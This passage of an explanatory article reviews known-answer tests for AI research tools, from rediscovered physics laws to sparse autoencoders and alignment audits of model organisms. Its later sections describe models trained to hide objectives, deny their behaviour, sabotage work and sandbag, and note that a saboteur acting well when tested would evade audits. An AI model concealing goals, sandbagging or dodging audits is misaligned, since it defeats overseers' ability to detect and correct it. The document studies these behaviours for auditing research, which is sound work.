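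Their known-answer test addressed this claim directly. They simulated particles that did follow the cube-root rule, under forces like those in the experiment, and the method recovered the charges correctly. If the method tended to exaggerate the exponent, this test would probably have revealed it. Recovering a famous law would have been much less relevant. The team also estimated each particle's mass in two ways, from its drag and from the forces between particles, and the estimates agreed well.

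The simulation could include only effects that the team had thought of, so some other feature of a real plasma might still distort the charges. The team also reports that the exponent rises with gas pressure, but they tried only three pressures, and three unrelated numbers would come out in rising order one time in six. They have no explanation for the trend, and collisions with the gas should push the exponent below 1/3.

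The study also found that the screening length, the distance over which the plasma hides a particle's charge, was greater for larger particles, although it was expected to depend only on the plasma. An earlier experiment had already reported this, so it is the least new of the findings as well as the one with the best independent support. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026) and *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (2026) both cite the newer study, but that doesn't show that anyone has repeated its charge measurements.

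Even if the charges are right, they depart from an accepted rule but don't establish a new law, because the team hasn't proposed a formula to replace the cube root.

### A robot that tested its own hypotheses

The robot scientist Adam studied what genes do in yeast and could test its proposals in a laboratory. According to King, one of its creators, Adam's software represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that could distinguish between them, used laboratory robots to run the experiments, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. For example, if either of two genes might encode a certain enzyme, growing yeast without one of them is a useful experiment when one hypothesis predicts poor growth and the other predicts normal growth.

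King considers Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. His claim hardly depends on the calibration argument, because each experiment directly tested a hypothesis. But Adam found facts about particular genes, not general laws. It also proposed the hypotheses, ran the experiments and interpreted the results itself. Checks by other methods are therefore valuable, because a fault in how Adam measured growth could have affected many conclusions.

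Adam's successor, Eve, applied the approach to drug discovery, and King traces today's self-driving laboratories to it. Such systems are well suited to keeping a fair count of successes and failures, because their software can log every hypothesis they test.

### Rediscovery and open-ended research in one study

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung ran the same kind of AI agents on both rediscovery and new research. Their system, Station, is a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. The research was about neural networks rather than nature.

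For the rediscovery tasks, Du and Chung took the main questions of three recent papers, withheld the answers and turned off web access. They had already split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items. Station recovered 62.7 percent of the items on average. Its highest score was 75.8 percent, for a paper on planning in a game-playing network, and its lowest was 41.9 percent, for one on memory. Four comparison setups averaged between 14 and 21 percent. Some of the models might have seen the planning paper in training, but the comparison setups used the same families of models and recovered far less, so recall from training alone can't explain Station's score.

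Station also worked on two questions without a paper to match. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a preference for cats, from number sequences written by another model that has it. The agents trained small add-ons to a model and found that the trait transferred best with medium-sized ones. Another team had independently reported the same pattern. Later work showed that the pattern disappears when there is enough data and the training speed is adjusted for each add-on size. Both teams' results apparently depended on the training settings, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

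The agents also found that large add-ons worked much better when confined to the network's early layers. Du and Chung believe this is new. They repeated the experiment with five animals and two sizes of add-on, and the early layers did better every time. But they don't know how the effect depends on training speed, so it might also weaken with better settings.

The other question was why models that read images sometimes describe things that aren't there. The agents proposed halving certain signals in the last two layers. Du and Chung tested this on 1,000 new examples, with the following results:

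| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, the agents' 40 examples | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, new examples | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, new examples | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, new examples | 89.8% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, new examples | 58.5% | 71.2% |

The change helped all four models, so the idea seems sound. But for the model the agents had used, the gain shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.8. The original 40 examples may have been harder, and the agents may also have settled on a change that happened to suit those examples.

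The study can't show whether success at rediscovery correlates with success at new research. Du and Chung didn't run the comparison setups on the two open-ended questions. They ran Station only once on each and picked the interesting findings by hand, so there is no success rate to compare with the 62.7 percent.

One smaller result suggests that a system can be good at recovering known findings and still propose weak new research. Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 research proposals in which the agents went beyond that paper's findings. The author gave 75 percent of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details, although this was the task on which Station recovered the most. The author may have favored their own line of research, and a proposal that seems dull can still lead to a useful finding.

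Station's reports are also a poor basis for counting failures. The agent that wrote them had instructions to present the strongest findings "without unnecessary hedging" and could omit negative results that weren't important to the main story, though it had to mark claims that were really uncertain. One of the comparison setups had instructions to include negative and contradictory evidence. This difference may have raised Station's score a little, because an item counted as recovered only if nothing else in the report contradicted it. It is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

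### The history of physics in reverse

Shalyt and colleagues argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that AI's contributions to physics have come in the reverse of the historical order. People began by predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did. They later found formulas that fitted data, such as Kepler's laws, and then built theories on general principles, such as relativity. AI research started with programs that extract formulas, including BACON and SINDy. Its most prominent recent successes are predictors, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, which don't provide an explicit law.

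Shalyt and colleagues admit this is a rough sketch. Kepler, for example, thought he was explaining the planets' motions, not just fitting a curve. They attribute the reversal to what researchers have chosen to build and don't think it is inevitable.

If only new results count, AI may not have moved from finding laws to making predictions, because it had found few new laws to begin with. BACON's laws were rediscoveries, whereas AlphaFold predicted protein shapes that its developers didn't know. Shalyt and colleagues give just three examples of new equations or theories from AI in physics, including the dark-matter formula, and no examples of a new principle or mathematical framework.

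They do think AI can be creative, and cite the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, both from 2026. These are mathematical results, which people can check without trusting their source.

They also warn that some subjects may not have simple laws. Physicists could often study one scale at a time, ignoring atoms when they described planets, but in much of chemistry and biology the scales can't be separated. The best result there may be an accurate prediction without a formula. If so, a program that always returns a short formula will be wrong more often in those subjects, however many physics laws it has recovered.

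### Successes without a number of attempts

On this evidence, none of the formulas or force measurements above is clearly a new law that other people have confirmed. They may still be right. For example, few people may have had a reason to test a formula for the overdensity of halos, so the lack of a published test is only weak evidence against it.

Several confirmed laws would show that these methods can find new ones, but working out how often they do would also require knowing how many laws they had proposed. Suppose ten methods all passed their rediscovery tests, and 60 percent of the laws they then proposed turned out to be right. Even this rate would support the calibration argument only if methods that failed such tests did worse. But developers have little reason to look for new laws with a method that can't recover old ones, so there are hardly any results from failed methods to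 compare with.

Du and Chung's comparison setups could help fill that gap, because they did badly at rediscovery and would run just as easily on the open-ended questions. Du and Chung have also published all of their agents' conversations, so someone could list every finding the agents reported on those questions, including the ones nobody thought interesting enough to mention, and test a random sample.

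## Checking interpretability tools against planted features and circuits

Interpretability research tries to work out what computation a trained AI model performs. Training sets the model's millions or billions of numbers automatically, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. If a researcher claims that certain parts of a model keep track of repeated names, there is usually no known answer to check the claim against, which is the same problem that law extraction has.

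Researchers can test a tool on planted ground truth, which they deliberately build into a model so that they know what the tool should find. It may be a behavior, a feature (a property the model represents, such as whether a text is in French) or a circuit (a group of components that carry out a task together).

### Networks with a known program inside

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens with no familiar objects to test it on. Hacking's manufactured grid gave microscopists such an object, and Tracr makes them for interpretability tools by converting short, human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer.

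One example is a program that computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the string x, a, c, x, the right answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the converted network, one layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and a later layer averages the marks up to each position. The marks have their own slot in the network's activity, so we can check whether a tool locates them correctly.

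Networks made this way are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero and no two features share space, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. A tool could do well by exploiting this, so Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on their networks as a minimum bar. They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to compress their variables. A compressed network for sorting numbers remained almost perfectly accurate, but it seemed to encode each number's target position in a different way, which made the answer key slightly wrong.

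InterpBench trains its networks to follow a chosen circuit. If someone runs the letter-counting program on the string a, c but swaps in the marks from the string x, c, its final answer changes from 0 to 1/2. Training adjusts the network until the same swap, made in the component meant to hold the marks, changes the network's answer in the same way. Components outside the circuit could still contribute to the answer, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped those components' activity and penalized any change in the output. They made 86 small networks and trained the main 16 until each passed both kinds of swap test every time on validation data.

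The team notes that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate. When they set components to zero instead of swapping their activity, some components outside the circuit also affected the output, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

In earlier tests on a few tasks, two circuit-finding methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, had performed about equally well, but ACDC was clearly better on the InterpBench networks. A third method did badly, though this may have little to do with its quality. It relies on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an internal signal changed slightly, and the gradients in these networks were unusually small. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this came from training the networks until they performed their tasks perfectly.

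*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 partly synthetic circuits to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does. The agents gave useful explanations, but the evidence that they can do this in ordinary models comes from one case study of an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

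Many parts of a language model respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions in its activity, one for each feature. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating these features.

It starts from a layer's activity on a piece of text, which is a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, **x**. An encoder gives a score to each entry in a large dictionary, often tens of thousands of entries, and sets most of the scores to zero. Each entry has a direction of its own. A decoder multiplies the directions of the active entries by their scores and adds them up to reconstruct the original activity:

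**x̂** = z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + …

where zⱼ is the score of entry j and **d**ⱼ is its direction. (Most versions also add a constant.) Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

as small as possible. The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most scores at zero. Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep a set number of the highest scores. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry and try to describe what they have in common.

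Suppose a layer's activity consists of only two numbers, and that the direction for French is (1, 0), for questions (0, 1) and for legal language (0.6, 0.8). The activity (1.2, 1.6) is exactly 2 times the legal direction, but also exactly 1.2 times the French direction plus 1.6 times the question direction. A sparse autoencoder would tend to use the legal direction because it needs only one entry, but that would be wrong if the text was a question in French. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so it can't reveal the mistake.

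### Good reconstruction, few true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They made artificial activity by mixing known features instead of using a language model. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each sample combined about 20 of them. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder and gave each one information that nobody would have for a real model, setting the dictionary to exactly 3,200 entries and the target to 20 active at a time.

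In the easier version, every feature was equally common. Three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. It keeps exactly 20 entries active for every sample, while BatchTopK only has to average 20. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule left less room for wrong solutions.

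In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. At the frequencies the team used, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all the times a feature is active. This helps explain how a dictionary can miss most features and still reconstruct the data fairly well. The missed features would matter to a researcher looking for a rare and dangerous one.

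### Dictionaries with random parts

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values. The partly random versions serve as negative controls, because a score that reflects learned features should drop sharply when the features are random.

The table gives results for the BatchTopK design on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Probing measures how accurately a single entry can identify a concept such as positive sentiment; guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether changing some entries alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

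| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that their baselines "match" fully trained sparse autoencoders. They took the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched on all of them. Across 30 comparisons on two models, full training was significantly better all 30 times at explaining variance, 21 times at probing and 20 times at editing. Still, the gaps are small given that the baseline dictionaries are partly random. The baseline with nearly fixed directions also scored 0.88 for how well a language model could describe its entries, against 0.90 for the fully trained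 autoencoder.

That "nearly random" dictionary could still learn a good deal about the true features, though. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to its starting value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two unrelated directions in this experiment's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The versions with fully fixed parts are better controls, and they did clearly worse at editing.

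Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. That seems right, because the results show that good scores are weak evidence that a dictionary contains true features, but not that the fully trained dictionaries lack them.

### Making the planted data more realistic

One objection to the artificial data is that its features occurred independently, while real ones are related. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features with more of the structure they expect in a language model. Some features tend to occur together. Others form hierarchies, so a feature like "dog" can be active only when "animal" is, and never at the same time as "bird". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of only 4,096 entries, because a real model probably has more features than any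 dictionary has entries.

No design recovered the features perfectly. The best reached an F1 score of about 0.88. An F1 score is high only if entries are active when their features are present and rarely active otherwise. Simple classifiers trained on the right answers averaged 0.974 for the most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was present. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this data, TopK again performed best.

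Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the data is realistic enough to be useful because it reproduces five patterns already seen in real models. For example, a design called Matryoshka finds better features than its rivals despite poor reconstruction, while one called Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but finds worse features. The planted data also revealed part of the reason. As the planted features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstructions improved but the features it found got worse, so it was apparently exploiting the overlaps.

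This argument is also a kind of rediscovery, since the developers knew the five patterns before they built the data. The main ranking of designs stayed the same when they changed the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy, which makes it less likely that they got it by tuning. But getting the same ranking under many settings doesn't show which settings resemble a real model.

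### Testing the benchmarks

Planted features can also show whether the usual scores for sparse autoencoders measure anything useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of these scores. Chanin trained 35 sparse autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data and compared how well each one recovered the planted features with how it scored on versions of three SAEBench tests.

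Two of the tests were poor measures of true recovery. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, for instance from data in which every doctor is a man. The tester removes the dictionary entries most associated with being male and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the entries for one profession damages recognition of that profession without affecting the others. The table gives the correlation between each score and true recovery, where 1 would mean the score ranks the sparse autoencoders perfectly. The standard setting removes 10 entries.

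| Test | 10 entries removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| The same, on features outside the dictionary | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

The last row is a negative control. A good score should not depend on features that the dictionary was too small to cover, but this one tracked recovery better on those features than on the ones it was supposed to measure. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary directly from the planted features, which was possible only because they were known. At the standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries.

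Probing did much better, with correlations of up to 0.87. But on some tasks almost every trained dictionary scored above 99 percent, although true recovery varied widely, so the test could not distinguish good dictionaries from very good ones.

Chanin then looked for the same problems in a real model. With 500 entries removed, both of the weak scores fell as training went on, as if training made the dictionaries worse. For targeted probe perturbation, this corrected the impression from the planted data, where the correlation at that setting was a fairly encouraging +0.60. Chanin also shuffled the directions among the entries of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, and its probing scores and the descriptions of its entries hardly changed. These scores depend only on when an entry is active, which helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues could fix the directions at random and lose little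 on probing.

The verdict on a benchmark can also depend on how the tester plants the features. At the standard setting, the correlation for SAEBench's spurious correlation removal score ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variations of the artificial data. A tester who used only the most favorable version would have judged the score excellent. Chanin couldn't test two other SAEBench scores this way because they need real language.

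### When a failure is the tool's fault

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find the circuits in their small networks won't give faithful results in leading language models, but success on these networks may not carry over to larger ones. As with easy rediscoveries, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

The asymmetry holds only if a good tool would probably have passed. In the easier test by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered nearly every feature from the same data, so the task was possible and the other three designs were at fault. The gradient-based method that did badly on InterpBench may not be at fault, because training the networks to perfection may have shrunk the gradients. If so, the method may work better on ordinary networks, and the claim by Gupta and colleagues is too strong for this method. Lindner and colleagues likewise mention that some methods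 may rely on properties of real models that compiled ones lack.

Some evidence suggests that the failures seen in artificial data also occur in real models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on different amounts of activity from Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference, but only 2 percent of the features closely matched. With 50 million, 29 percent did. This shows that good reconstruction in a real model doesn't determine which features an autoencoder finds. It doesn't prove that any of the autoencoders is wrong, because they might have found different subsets of the true features.

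Success on planted features is harder to generalize to real models. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did well only because their planted data was simple, since on Gemma-2-2B partly random versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained one. But by their own argument, those scores can't show whether a dictionary has found true features, so nobody knows how well TopK finds them in Gemma-2-2B.

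TopK's success would transfer to real models if they, like the planted data, represent information as a sum of a few active features with one direction each. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that some features are instead circular, as a feature for the time of day might be, with midnight next to both 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. A sparse autoencoder gives each entry a single direction, so it might split the circle into several entries that look unrelated. Tests that plant only single-direction features would not reveal this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to plant more complicated shapes in future, but they consider the most important limit of their data to be "unknown unknowns", the properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

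## Checking auditing tools against planted behaviours

An alignment audit is a search for tendencies that an AI model's developers didn't intend, such as flattering users or sabotaging certain kinds of work. If the auditors find nothing, the model may have none, or they may have missed something.

To measure how often auditors miss things, researchers use model organisms, which are AI models they have trained to have a particular behavior. A tool that finds the planted behavior has passed a known-answer test. Researchers hope that it will also find behaviors that arose by themselves during ordinary training.

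### A blind search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues challenged four teams of researchers to find a hidden objective in a language model. The model had learned to exploit the systematic biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often.

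Three of the four teams won this blind auditing game. But with so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent, and that range applies only to this one objective.

Unlike a person, an AI agent can play the game repeatedly without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that solved this game in 13 percent of attempts. It often fixated on its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent, so these figures may not hold for other models.

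### Fourteen behaviors in fifty-six models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a much larger set of organisms, made by planting 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some of the behaviors, such as flattery, show up in many answers, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one organism gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

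The team planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behavior, along with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having the behavior. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. The milder version of this training taught the models to imitate evasive answers, and the stricter version also penalized confessions. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 organisms.

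The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with an organism, sometimes using an extra tool, and finishes with ten guesses. It succeeds if another language model grades at least one guess as correct. The table gives its success rate across all the organisms.

| What the agent could do besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have the organism continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
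| Have the organism write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Supply the first words of the organism's replies | 51.6% |
| Push the organism's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and without it they were no better than chat alone. Tools that use the organism's internal activity did worse than the best of the others, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average. The honesty tool did harm because organisms often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

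How the team planted a behavior mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on document-trained organisms with the milder training against confession, and 22.2 percent of the time on conversation-trained organisms with the stricter training. In the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools only on organisms with the milder training, which may explain part of the gap.

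An auditing tool can benefit from the way a behavior was planted, as it did with the organism that favors Anthropic researchers. When the agent made this organism write the user's messages, it wrote messages in which users claimed to work at Anthropic, as the users in its training data had. The agent followed this clue and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the team had planted it. A model that had come to favor Anthropic researchers in some other way might not have written such messages.

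The scoring is also generous, because a real auditor with ten guesses wouldn't know which one was right. AuditBench has no clean models as negative controls. But the test may be too hard in another respect, because a behaviour that arises by itself may come without any training against confession, so just asking the model might reveal it.

### Traces of narrow training

Researchers may plant a false belief about baking cakes by training a model on thousands of documents, all about cakes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such narrow training affects a model's internal activity even when it reads unrelated text.

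They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through a model before and after the narrow training. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

difference = average activity after training − average activity before

They then translated this difference into words. For a model with a planted love of cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the difference to the trained model's activity while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, this model wrote about cat coffee.

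The team tested 33 organisms built from seven models. An agent based on GPT-5 that received these traces and could ask the model five questions identified the general subject or purpose of the training for 91 percent of the organisms. The best agent without the traces did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. With the traces and no questions, the figure was 82 percent.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time. They tested this on three models by removing the difference from the models' activity. All three got worse at predicting their training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left few traces or none.

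A tool could therefore do well on these organisms by detecting signs of narrow training that a naturally occurring behaviour wouldn't leave. The organisms would then be unusually clear cases, and testing on them would introduce spectrum bias.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, and one ordinary document for every ten about the planted belief made a large difference. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. But mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in one of the three models, so the agents may have done worse partly because there was less to find.

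### The same behavior planted in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by matching organisms for how strongly they show a behavior. They planted three harmless behaviors in two small open models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the military comes up. They made 61 organisms using seven training methods.

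For each organism, they measured the share of answers to relevant prompts that showed the behavior. They then adjusted the speed and amount of training until organisms with the same behavior showed it at similar rates, mostly within 6 percentage points of a reference organism. Suppose one organism mentions submarines in 90 percent of its answers about the military and another in 30 percent. If a tool works better on the first, the reason may be the stronger behavior rather than the training method. Matching the rates largely removes that explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues had not matched their organisms in this way.

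The team also checked that the behaviours rarely appeared in unrelated answers. They excluded the document-trained submarine organisms from their main results because a language model could partly guess the behaviour from ordinary output.

Most of the training methods add the behaviour to a finished model. Szablewski and colleagues also used a more realistic method, which they call integrated training, that plants the behaviour while the model is still learning other things. They could do this with OLMo 2 because its training data are public. One stage of its training uses pairs of answers to teach the model to favour the better one. The team changed some of these pairs to favour the planted behaviour, then reran the whole stage.

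Another 96 organisms came from distillation, in which a fresh model learns from a teacher model's answers. Most of the teachers were earlier organisms.

They then tried four tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Steering takes the difference found by Minder and colleagues' method and adds it to a model's activity. The logit lens translates the activity partway through a model into words, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes between layers. The table shows how often an investigator using activation oracles identified the behaviour.

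| Organisms | Behavior identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from conversation-trained organisms | 28.9% |
| Distilled from document-trained organisms | 21.7% |
| Distilled from organisms with answer-pair training added at the end | 6.0% |
| Distilled from organisms with integrated training | 4.8% |

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest score for nearly every combination of behavior and model, both with activation oracles and with steering. Results with the logit lens were less consistent, and for the Italian-food behavior the integrated organism was not among the hardest to read. The ranking of the other training methods varied with the behavior, the base model and the tool. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the cake organisms, so luck in training probably doesn't explain these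 results.

Integrated organisms are harder to read, probably in part because they learn the behavior along with many other things, so the training leaves a less distinctive trace. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled organisms are harder to read for a different reason. Documents written to plant a behavior often have an unnatural style, which may leave its own mark on a model, but a distilled organism learns from its teacher's ordinary answers and never sees those documents. Distilled organisms are therefore useful as hard tests, but they aren't necessarily more realistic, since most unwanted behaviors presumably don't come from copying a model that someone built to have them.

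Mixing in ordinary data had no consistent effect when the behaviour was equally strong with and without it. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Weaker beliefs may therefore explain some of the drop that Minder and colleagues saw, although the two teams also used different tools.

All four tools can compare an organism with the model it came from, and those that the team also tried without this comparison generally did worse. This is a serious limitation for real audits, because developers often have no version of a model that is the same except for the unwanted behaviour. The organisms had only about a billion parameters each, though, and results could differ for larger models with dangerous behaviours.

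### What makes an organism realistic

Two organisms can show a behavior equally often and still differ in other ways. Both members of one pair from the Lottery set showed the planted cake beliefs about 71 percent of the time, but one of them repeated itself endlessly in ordinary chat. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking every organism against three objectives:

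- It shows the behavior when it should, and not when the trigger is missing.
- It keeps the original model's knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
- Its written reasoning and internal activity look natural. A judge should find it hard to tell its reasoning from the original model's, and differences in activity shouldn't give the behavior away.

To meet all three, they suggest averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model:

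new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

The mixture is the unchanged organism at q = 1 and the original model at q = 0. In one organism, which had learned to choose aggressive treatments for young patients, lowering q to 0.8 left the planted bias about as strong as before. Across all the mixtures tested, lowering q raised the organism's accuracy on medical questions from 82 to 97 percent of the original model's, but the bias became too weak once q fell to 0.6.

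Wang and colleagues also reexamined 19 of the Lottery organisms. The logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's abilities. Its performance correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a general knowledge test and at 0.61 with their chat quality. This complicates the idea that realistic organisms are harder to read. An organism can be realistic in how it acquired a behaviour or in how much of the original model it preserves, and the two kinds of realism may affect a tool differently.

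Wang and colleagues' own medical organisms don't show a consistent pattern either. Better chat quality correlated with fewer relevant words from the Jacobian lens among the organisms with a planted gender bias, while higher medical accuracy correlated with more of them among those with a planted racial bias. Wang and colleagues note that these are only correlations, so they can't say that preserving a model's abilities causes a tool to work better or worse.

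The teams also disagree about mixing in ordinary data. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible without losing the planted behavior. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to, because it changed how their organisms reasoned. After one mixture, 11.1 percent of the written reasoning came as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5 percent for the original model. Their medical organisms already had almost no readable traces, so there was little for mixing to improve.

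### Why planted tests are still useful

Planted behaviors allow controlled tests that known laws of nature don't. Researchers can choose behaviors at random, plant them in some copies of a model and leave other copies clean, then measure both misses and false alarms under the same conditions. Nobody can pick an undiscovered law at random, or make a set of planets that follow no law. A model with a planted behavior is also a real language model, and may be a close relative of the one that needs auditing, whereas an altered law exists only in a simulator.

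In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audits on five versions of a Claude model: three they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two benign controls. An automated agent probed all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

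Bowman judged all five models correctly, which someone flipping a coin for each would do only one time in 32. But the agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in a few transcripts got lost among thousands of others. Bowman caught the other two by reading the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behavior. The success therefore belongs to the agent and an experienced human working together, which is roughly the procedure Anthropic uses.

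With only five models tested, the audit could still, at 95 percent confidence, miss as many as 63 percent of similar saboteurs and wrongly flag as many as 78 percent of similar benign models. These saboteurs also made no effort to hide. A saboteur that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested would be much harder to catch.

Clean controls can also reveal a problem that planted behaviours alone would miss. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built models that deliberately do badly on tests, and another team tried to pick them out. To win outright, the second team had to be at least 90 percent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50 percent confident that any benign model was. One way to detect sandbagging is to train a model further and see whether its scores jump. But in the study, the scores of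 benign models sometimes rose too, so this method is prone to false alarms.

Tests are also easy to repeat. Sixteen attempts on each of AuditBench's 56 organisms with each of 13 setups come to more than 11,000 audits. Repetition gives precise success rates for those organisms, but they cover only 14 behaviours.

Varying the method of planting may be the most valuable option. If a tool found behaviors equally well however researchers had planted them, its success probably wouldn't depend much on the planting, and auditors would have good reason to expect it to work on behaviors that nobody planted. But in the results so far, activation oracles worked about four times as often on the directly trained organisms as a whole as on those with integrated training, so an auditor can't tell which rate, if either, applies to a naturally occurring behavior.

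### From planted behaviors to working monitors

Anthropic already uses such tools on real models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* reports that methods from the original auditing game informed later audits of production models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool that Anthropic has used on both planted and natural behaviors. One language model turns internal activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from it. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction, which doesn't directly require the description to be true.

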